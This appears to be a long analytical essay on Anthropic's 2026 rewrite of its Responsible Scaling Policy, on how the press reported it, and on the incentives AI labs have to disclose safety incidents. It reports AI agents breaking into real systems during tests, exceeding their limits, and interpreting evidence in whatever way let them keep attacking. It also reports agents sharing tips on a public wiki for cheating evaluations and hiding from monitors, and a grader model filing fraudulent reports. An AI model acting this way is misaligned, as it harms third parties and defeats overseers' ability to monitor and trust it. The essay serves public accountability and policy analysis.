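Programmers found out about Fable 5's new classifier when it interrupted their work. Almost nobody learns about a frontier safety framework by using a model, because the framework mostly concerns models that don't exist yet. When a lab changes its framework, people usually react to a news story about the change, so whether they reward or punish the lab depends on what reporters wrote.

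On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a rewritten version, 3.0. The change was hard to report accurately. Most reporters got the main fact right, but they were less accurate about how firm the old promise had been, what replaced it, and why Anthropic had changed it.

### What Anthropic removed and added

Anthropic built the policy around thresholds. Each one pairs a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, with the safeguards a model with that ability needs. It calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, and since May 2025 it has used the third, ASL-3, for its most capable models.

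In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models reached a capability level before the safeguards for that level were ready. The policy included a similar promise through version 2.2 (Anthropic, 2025), but version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026) does not.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
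|---|---|---|
| Models that could cause a catastrophe | Anthropic won't train or release them without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | No general promise; Anthropic will explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required above certain thresholds | Anthropic will keep or improve them, whatever its rivals do |
| Security against theft by governments | Required for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress | A recommendation for the whole industry |
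| Rivals | A footnote lets Anthropic lower its requirements if a less careful rival reaches a threshold or is about to | An appendix promises delays in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards with each release | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers the riskiest internal models |
| Plans | Stricter levels, mostly still undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
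| Outside review | A yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same, plus a review of some Risk Reports |

Anthropic said it would work towards outside review of all its Risk Reports, but it promised a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The public version also leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk for themselves.

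Suppose Anthropic had a highly capable model and no safeguards to match. What it would have to do depends on its rivals:

- If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it must wait under both versions.
- If every rival at that level has strong safeguards, it must also wait under both, although under version 3.0 only until it matches them.
- If a rival has such a model with weak safeguards, it could go ahead under both. Under version 2.2 it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Under version 3.0 it would have to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, and if the comparison with rivals played a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that helps oversee the company) would have to approve.
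- If it can't tell how close its rivals are or how careful they are, it had to wait under version 2.2 but doesn't under version 3.0.

The last case is the most likely, since labs keep their unreleased models secret. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the website of the research centre GovAI, describes the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if other labs were careless. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if other labs do the same or if it has a clear lead.

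Anthropic also removed some dangers from the policy altogether. Williams and Freund noticed that the policy no longer included nuclear and radiological weapons, or cyberattacks, which Anthropic had earlier listed as an ability to keep investigating. It gave no reason. Less than four months later, the government forced Fable 5 offline over its hacking abilities. Anthropic had built classifiers against cyberattacks anyway, so the omission doesn't mean it ignored the danger, but the policy is an incomplete guide to the company's safeguards.

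### Seven headlines

TIME published the news first, with an interview with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The wiki page Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) preserves its headline. The Wall Street Journal's was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", which thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought oversimplified but not wrong. Five others were much alike:

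- CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), a CNN story
- Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*
- Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols*
- GigaLaw's *Anthropic, Facing Competition, Scales Back Safety Commitment*, a summary of a news report
- Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*

All seven headlines describe a loss, and none mentions anything Anthropic added. That is normal for headlines, so the articles are a fairer test. The table compares the CNN and Engadget stories with a short item in Semafor.

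| Did the article mention… | Semafor | CNN, on CP24 | Engadget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end of the promise to pause? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Frontier Safety Roadmap? | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Risk Reports? | No | No | Yes |
| That the existing safeguards would stay? | No | No | No |
| The cases in which Anthropic still promises to delay? | No | No | No |
| The old footnote about rivals? | No | No | No |

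Semafor's item has only three paragraphs, so it had to leave things out. The most important omission is the footnote, because without it readers would think Anthropic had given up an unconditional promise. The old promise already had an exception for careless rivals, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the promise.

Several writers also made the old promise sound stricter than it was. Semafor wrote that Anthropic would have stopped training unless it could be "certain" that the AI would be safe, and TIME wrote of a "guarantee". The policy required safeguards that kept risk at an acceptable level, which is a lower standard. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* went further and described a commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI. Anthropic had promised to put safeguards on dangerous models, which would not rule out catastrophic harm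 if the safeguards failed.

Engadget wrote that Anthropic was changing the policy "to lower safety guardrails", and Gizmodo's headline gives the same impression. Anthropic withdrew a promise about future safeguards but, as Williams and Freund point out, lowered none of its existing ones. A customer who read this coverage might reasonably, but wrongly, have thought that Claude had become more dangerous that week.

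GigaLaw's summary makes a different mistake by reporting that Anthropic "previously paused development work" on dangerous models and would end this practice if a competitor released a comparable one. Anthropic had only promised to pause if necessary, and Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. The exception is also wider than the summary suggests. Anthropic's promise to wait while it is in the lead lapses once it no longer has clear evidence that rivals are well behind, which could happen long before any of them releases a comparable model.

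Shapero came closest, writing that Anthropic had removed its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. That is almost exactly what Anthropic had promised in 2023. "Narrows" is fairly accurate for highly capable models, though it may sound like a euphemism, because Anthropic still promises to delay them in some cases.

Much of the exaggeration started with Anthropic. It summarised the policy at the front of version 2.2 as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and put the exception in a footnote on page 13. Anthropic had earlier called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies. TIME was therefore justified in calling it the flagship pledge.

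Anthropic didn't make the comparison easy either. Its page of past versions has a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for version 2.2 and for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but not for 3.0. The changelog entry for 3.0 describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a blog post. Reporters had to compare two long documents by hand or rely on the company's summary.

### The Pentagon explanation

Three of the seven headlines linked the change to the Pentagon. The timing was suspicious, because on the day Anthropic published version 3.0, Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until Friday to lift the limits on military use of Claude. Gizmodo found it hard not to read the change "in that light". CNN said it was unclear whether the two events were connected, but its article put them on the same Tuesday in one paragraph and a day apart in another.

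The evidence mostly suggests that the ultimatum didn't cause the policy changes. According to thezvi, Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that many staff had access to early discussion of a similar policy in January 2025, and that even more could see drafts close to the final text for at least three months before its release. That was well before the ultimatum. The board approved the changes only shortly before publication, so the dispute might have affected the date, but it can't explain most of the content.

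The change also did not give Hegseth anything he had asked for. He wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which were in its contracts and usage policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks and contained neither limit. SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* reports that Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told CNN the change was about Anthropic's confidence in its product, not military pressure.

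Engadget's headline placed the change "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign". Anyone who saw only that headline would probably have concluded that Anthropic was giving in to Hegseth, but two days later the company refused to do so.

### A broken promise?

Anthropic's 2026 change to the policy goes against two passages it wrote in 2023. In one, it said it expected most updates to be incremental, and it described only one situation that would justify a substantial loosening, an extreme emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. In the other, it said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Some of Anthropic's defenders deny that it broke a promise, because it had always said that it might revise the policy.

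Anthropic's staff had encouraged people to rely on the promise. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. thezvi quotes both men and concludes that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. Thomas conceded that he and many colleagues had shown poor judgement by making the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, but he thinks the new policy is better.

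### Did competition force it?

CNN reported that Anthropic had loosened the policy "in response to competition". Kaplan's interview with TIME supports that, since he said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in version 3.0 that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research.

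This is a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice leads to a bad result for everyone. Suppose three labs each add two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from six points to four. Anthropic expects other things to change, so the total might barely fall or even rise. But every lab can make this argument, and if they all do, the risk stays at six points while each describes its own share as small. thezvi expects the argument to become an excuse for going ahead with almost anything.

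"Forced" is too strong a word for what happened in February. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the promise before the promise had required it to pause. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but think Anthropic should therefore campaign harder for regulation, which the company considers the only adequate solution. CP24 reported, though, that the company had recently given $20 million to a political group that supports AI safeguards.

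### The case for admitting it

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably as they studied the text. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and actually paused, which by its own account would have left it behind. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even if it wasn't. They prefer the third option, dropping the promise openly and offering more information instead.

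They also report Anthropic's argument that the old rules discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had passed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason to find that it hadn't. A Risk Report doesn't automatically trigger either, which should make it easier for the company to admit that a model is dangerous.

A lab that stopped training its best model would give governments credible evidence that it believed its own warnings, and they might act on it. Williams and Freund doubt that a Risk Report would cause as much alarm if it called the danger unacceptable and then justified going ahead. According to Engadget, Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, liked the new reports but worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger could increase gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm.

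Good reasons for admitting that a policy was unworkable don't refute the charge that abandoning it broke a promise. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon its old policy, which he considers unworkable, but also that people should hold the company to account for having committed to it. This seems right to me to the extent that future promises matter, because if an honest explanation removed the whole penalty, a lab could promise anything and explain later.

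### The loosening and the refusal

Anthropic loosened one safeguard on a Tuesday and refused to loosen another that Thursday. The public reacted much more strongly to the refusal. Claude became the top app in Apple's US store that weekend, and it kept most of its new users. Jack Shanahan called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" despite having run Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme, as OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reports.

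Nobody has published a measurement of how customers reacted to the policy change, and one would be hard to make because only about two days separated TIME's article from the refusal. Daily downloads and cancellations for that Wednesday and Thursday might show a reaction, but the published daily increases for Claude start on the Friday, when the Pentagon dispute was already dominating the news. Those figures also leave out business customers, who sign longer contracts and may care more about a company's written policies.

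The visible damage was to Anthropic's reputation among people who follow AI safety closely. thezvi wrote that Anthropic's staff should stop using the word "committed", and others said they would no longer believe the company's promises. These critics matter out of proportion to their number because Anthropic recruits from the same community. Thomas acknowledged that the policy had played some role in attracting staff who cared about safety, although he thought the company's talk of not advancing the frontier of AI had mattered more.

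The refusal was also much easier to follow. It had an opponent, a deadline and a contract that Anthropic stood to lose. The policy change might matter only if Anthropic someday trains a model it can't make safe, and nobody can say who would then be harmed. The public may also have been right to give more credit for the refusal. thezvi trusts a lab that takes a stand now more than one that says it will take a stand later.

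The two reactions are connected, though. Anthropic's refusal on Thursday may have reduced criticism of Tuesday's change. If the company had given in, reporters would probably have treated Tuesday's change as the first step in backing down, and it might have hurt the company far more.

### Edits that nobody announced

Version 3.0 came with a blog post and an interview, but Anthropic made an earlier loosening in a footnote. In version 2.0, released in October 2024, it widened the emergency exception from rogue states to any developer that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. The changelog entry for that version lists 11 notable changes, but not this one. The entry opens with a statement that Anthropic was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

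Anthropic did record the next change, which dropped a 2023 promise to define the tests for ASL-4 before training a model that needed ASL-3. It removed the promise in March 2025, in version 2.1 of its policy, and explained in the changelog that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. Seven weeks later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, without having published the detailed tests. A journalist reported the discrepancy on launch day but later had to amend the article because Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy.

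Eight days before that launch, Anthropic made another change, which relaxed the ASL-3 security standard just before the company had to meet it. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the insiders it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with lasting access to the systems that hold a model's weights. Anthropic argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to jailbreak the model than to steal it, which may be true.

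Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses. The company deleted the phrase in a rewrite that it said made the rules clearer, and The Intercept reported the deletion within days. The policy still banned using the company's models to develop weapons, so the change was narrower than the deletion suggests. But it removed an obvious obstacle to working with the Pentagon, and two years later OpenAI agreed to do so on classified systems.

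So many employees protested against Project Maven in 2018 that Google didn't renew its contract and promised not to use AI in weapons, according to OPB. In February 2025 Google removed that promise from its published AI principles, along with one about surveillance. The blog post announcing the new principles stressed global competition and didn't draw attention to the removals. The Washington Post reported the change the same day.

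Reporters found the deletions at OpenAI and Google quickly, probably because each removed a memorable promise from a short public page. Anthropic's footnote left the promise in place but added an exception to it in a long technical document. Under the hopeful view's own formula, the footnote was much less likely to be exposed, even though it weakened the promise more than some edits that made the news.

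### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and explained the changes in the changelog of version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In version 3.1, released in April, five weeks after the headlines about the dropped pledge, Anthropic added that it might pause even where it hadn't promised to. In the current wording, it "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic called this mostly a clarification, and it doesn't restore the promise. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This tightened the policy by taking some of the choice away from management.

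The most technical revisions concern the threshold for a highly capable model, which determines when the promises of delay and outside review apply. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will treat the threshold as passed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress roughly doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI's help, but AI keeps it at the usual pace. Anthropic wouldn't count this as a doubling, even though progress would be twice as fast as without AI, because the overall pace wouldn't have changed. It argues that such a trend might simply continue, and that the threshold should catch the start of a runaway acceleration. The wording of version 3.0 could be read either way on this case.

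Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose in general terms when it has cut material from a public Risk Report. But it requires Anthropic to show the complete report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited secrecy and the company's growth as reasons. In version 3.0, it had described the wide readership as a check on its redactions, because staff who saw the full report could object if the public version left out too much. Employees who see the full report can still object, but management presumably now chooses who sees it.

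## Whether labs pay a price for candour

Outsiders learn about most safeguard failures only if the lab reports them. If labs that report failures do worse than labs that don't, public pressure encourages labs to keep quiet, which undermines the hopeful view. Anthropic had reason to worry about this after June, when one paragraph in its own system card started the backlash over Fable 5's hidden limit.

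### Why silence should look guilty

Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, separately explained why companies might publish bad news even if no law required it. Economists call the argument "unraveling".

Suppose five labs have had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious incidents this year, and each can prove its number. If they all keep quiet, a sceptical public assumes that each has had the average, 2. The labs with 0 and 1 look better if they publish, so they do. The average for the silent labs is now 3, so the lab with 2 publishes as well. That leaves an average of 3.5, so the lab with 3 publishes. Only the lab with 4 is still silent, and the public can infer its number.

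This works only if people notice when a lab stays silent. Suppose half the public never thinks about incidents until it hears of one, and so treats a silent lab as if it had none. The labs with 0 and 1 incidents still publish. The other half of the public, the sceptics, assumes that the remaining three labs have had 3 each, so the average across the whole public is 1.5. The lab with 2 would look worse if it published, so it stays silent, as do the two labs with more.

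Unraveling also fails if a lab may not know how many incidents it has had. A lab that hasn't searched its records can truthfully say that it knows of none, and outsiders can't easily tell it from a lab that searched and found none. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI found incidents by going back through old records, so this problem does apply to AI labs.

### When silence is cheaper

A lab that has found an incident can compare the cost of disclosing it with the expected cost of staying silent. Let *D* be the cost of disclosure, *r* the chance that someone else will reveal the incident, and *L* the cost to the lab if they do. Disclosure has the lower expected cost if *D* is less than *r* × *L*. If *D* is $5 million and *L* is $20 million, for example, this is true when *r* is above 0.25. *L* is larger than *D* because a lab that is found out has to answer for its silence as well as the incident.

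People at the labs seem to think *D* is considerable. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that Jack Clark of Anthropic praised OpenAI for a post about safety problems with models it was using internally, and remarked on the "many counter-incentives" to publishing such things.

The incidents of 2026 are a rough test of the rule. In most of them, models being tested got into real computer systems without permission.

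| Incident | When it happened | When the lab knew | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude breaks into three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| A fourth Claude break-in | January | August | Anthropic, 9 September |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring, until June | Disputed | Outside researchers and Reuters, early September |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | The Australian government, late September |
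| OpenAI model spends from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | OpenAI, mid-October |

### Anthropic goes looking

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Someone had reported the intrusion to the authorities before either company understood what was happening, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet, and *r* was close to 1.

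In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic said it began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July because of OpenAI's report, and found three break-ins the next day. Claude had been looking for hidden information in what its instructions called a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

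The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, so a lab that looked only at its victims would have put *r* quite low. But OpenAI's report had made reporters and politicians curious about other labs, and it had probably made disclosure less damaging too, since Anthropic would not be the first. If *r* rose from, say, 0.1 to 0.4, the expected loss from silence in the example above would rise from 2 to 8, and disclosure would become the better option. Meta also reported in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This looks like unraveling, although it started only once a breach was impossible to hide.

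Anthropic got little goodwill from the press for disclosing promptly. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the disclosure was a real worry or marketing. Chirag Mehta, an analyst at the firm, mockingly paraphrased the disclosure as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3."

His criticism of the comparison had some merit. Anthropic had ended its post with four ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, all flattering to Anthropic, and two of these claims did not hold up. One was that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was more to blame than the model. The other was that its newest model stopped when it realised its target was real.

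On 9 September Anthropic withdrew the first explanation. Its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, editing the evidence it could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless. The model that had originally stopped carried on attacking in most of its reruns, so Anthropic thought its decision to stop might have been luck.

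Anthropic said it made the mistake because it wanted to disclose quickly. That is plausible, since six days is not long to investigate a model's reasoning, but it also means the quickly published July post was too favourable to the company. Someone who read only that post would have come away thinking mainly about a misconfigured network.

The correction is more impressive because it made Anthropic look worse. But the company had agreed to an investigation by the testing group METR, with access to transcripts and staff, and METR might well have reached the same conclusion. Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR that its first search had missed. Inviting investigators therefore raises *r* for everything else in a lab's files.

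### Admissions that nobody could have forced

The simple rule fits Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, less well. Anthropic admitted that some training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. During a month-long freeze that began in April, it had flagged more than 10% of its training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) for problems such as being open to cheating. Human reviewers had also dismissed some genuine warnings as false alarms. Outsiders could hardly have discovered any of this, so *r* × *L* was close to zero.

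Anthropic must have expected some benefit, *B*, from being open, so the condition becomes *D* < *r* × *L* + *B*. Researchers it hopes to hire may respect the openness, and other labs can learn from the mistakes. Examples of misbehaving models also help Anthropic argue for a coordinated slowdown across the whole industry, which it wants.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors out, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). If officials believe that, a frank report can make them trust a lab less. TechSpot criticised the August post for a different reason, calling it a "mea culpa" in "classic corpo-speak".

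### The wiki

OpenAI stayed quiet about a stranger incident. For about two months its agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers, as a message board. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on how to cheat on OpenAI's tests and hide from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a way round the deletions on a backup page.

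The research group Nightingale Collective pieced this together. Around half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and the edits stopped abruptly after visits from people connected with the company. The researchers inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone but didn't say when it had learned of the incident.

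By the simple rule, silence was a poor choice, because the evidence was on a public website and OpenAI's name appeared throughout it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so thousands of new ones were bound to look odd to any visitor. OpenAI may have misjudged *r*, or never made the calculation. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it wrote that it had considered the episode similar to examples of misbehaviour it had already shared.

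The criticism was mostly about OpenAI's silence. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan now complained that it had refused to answer, and promised hearings if the Democrats won the House. Because a dormant wiki is a fairly minor target, this is the best evidence from 2026 that labs are punished for concealment itself. The evidence is imperfect, since news of agents helping each other to deceive their monitors would have alarmed people whenever it came out.

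### An email to the wrong inbox

The Medicare breach shows that telling the victim late can be nearly as bad as not telling them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing "billions" of test and training runs. It took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, which runs the portal.

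OpenAI notified the agency by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public, at 2:42 in the morning. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing. Nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, though for far less of it than OpenAI was.

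OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. The harm seems to have been small, and much of the coverage was about the delay in disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) puts the delay in its headline. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) credits the Australian government with revealing the breach, so OpenAINF took the criticism that followed disclosure without getting credit for disclosing.

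The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. A prompt phone call might have reduced the anger at OpenAI, but the government would still have had to deal with an AI agent inside one of its systems.

### OpenAI's nineteen cases

By the time Albanese spoke, OpenAI had begun publishing incidents regularly. It released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with six reports, eleven days after acknowledging the wiki episode. By mid-October it had published 19. Fortune covered the first batch under a headline that combined credit with alarm: *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

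Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and months passed before OpenAI discovered or disclosed them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that all four cases in the October batch dated from June, and that OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from an unnamed government website that had at first blocked it. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical.

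OpenAI has since disclosed at least one incident faster. On 6 October a model that it used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings, and OpenAI had published this by 16 October. If a lab reports incidents often, each report may also do it less harm, because the twentieth report of a misbehaving agent is less newsworthy than the first.

But the scheme is voluntary, and OpenAI wrote its rules. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the US so far wouldn't cover these events. The public can't count any cases OpenAI left out. Any estimate of *r* from the record has the same problem, because the record omits incidents that nobody discovered or disclosed.

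### Did officials punish the candour or the incidents?

Regulators gave Anthropic little obvious credit for being quicker. On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, Axios reported that Anthropic had said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

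The European Commission also treated the two companies alike. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month.

One reply is that officials were responding to the break-ins and would have been negligent to ignore them. There is good evidence for this. According to Walker, the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so July's disclosures can't have started it. European law also requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days and within two days for the most severe. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't say when. A regulator that receives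 such reports can be expected to ask about them.

The reply is probably right about officials' motives, but it doesn't make candour any cheaper. Suppose everyone who learns of an incident imposes a penalty *I* for the incident itself, and adds *S* if the lab hid it. Disclosing costs *I*, while getting caught costs *I* + *S*, so disclosure pays only if

*r* > *I* / (*I* + *S*)

With *I* = 5 and *S* = 15, the threshold is again 0.25. Although nobody in this example punishes honesty, a lab still saves money by keeping quiet if it thinks it is unlikely to be caught. If officials halved the penalty for labs that reported promptly, disclosing would cost 2.5 and the threshold would fall to 0.125.

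OpenAI did face legal trouble that Anthropic seems to have avoided. Florida's attorney general asked a court for an injunction against it, alleging inadequate safety measures, and a public interest law group sued it over the Hugging Face breach. This may have been because OpenAI was slower, but its models had also done more. By OpenAI's own count, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and they had exploited an unknown software flaw to escape. With only two companies and such different incidents, it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the delay and how much from the damage.

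Customers don't seem to have punished either company much, since ChatGPT and Claude were both still growing that autumn. Most people use chatbots for things that have little to do with break-ins during testing, so officials, reporters and the courts probably account for most of *D*.

### Ninety pages of risk

Investors can make silence expensive. A company that sells shares to the public in the US must describe the main risks to its business, and shareholders may sue if it left out a serious one that later came about. *L* is therefore large. *D* is usually small, because every such company publishes a list of risks and investors expect it to sound gloomy.

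Anthropic published its S-1 filing on 26 October. The risk section is 90 pages long, a figure ABC News put in its headline, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as in Meta's filing, and calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. Anthropic warned that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also wrote that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). According to the headline of Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), the other risks include the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's reputation.

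The length is less remarkable than it sounds, since the risk section of Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker, runs to 50,400 words according to Mills' chart. Lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of, and an investor can't tell from the list alone which ones worry the managers most.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had nearly the opposite impression from the one the headlines gave. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems with controlling its models as ordinary. He thought the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

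Anthropic had told the public in August that it sometimes puts safety ahead of speed, but it had a commercial reason to play down that willingness to investors. An investor could reasonably see strict safeguards as a risk, since they turn away paying customers, and a promise to hold back a dangerous model might cost far more. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it wouldn't slow down on its own and would lose to its rivals if it didn't get AI to improve itself.

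## How a lab can announce a change and be believed

On 30 November, five weeks after Anthropic filed those risk factors, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had, on its own, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If Mowshowitz read the filing correctly, Anthropic told investors one thing in October and the public nearly the opposite in November, and outsiders can't tell from the words alone which to believe.

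Rosenstock argues that a company's statement of good intentions can't work as a signal by itself. The statement has to go together reliably with good conduct, and that happens only if a company without good intentions would have some reason not to make it. Usually the reason is that the company would have to give something up to make the statement.

### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, describes four kinds of costly signals, which it defines as statements or actions that will damage the sender's political position, reputation or finances if it doesn't follow through.

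| Kind | When the sender pays | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does next | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | In the future, as the commitment continues | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can win some of it back | Investment in AI models that people can interpret |

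The kinds of signal differ in whether they give the sender a continuing reason to follow through. Once a lab has spent $50 million on a testing centre, the money is gone whether or not the lab heeds the test results, so the spending gives it no further reason to heed them. A lab that has tied its hands still stands to lose something if it breaks its commitment.

Patell and Guest (*Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026) apply the same four kinds to the harder problem of how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that costs which only convey information would be enough, because an aggressive state could bear them, wait until it had the AI, and then do as it liked. They think costs that change a state's later incentives are more promising, but hard to set up and perhaps too large for politicians to accept.

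### Claude waited and ChatGPT didn't

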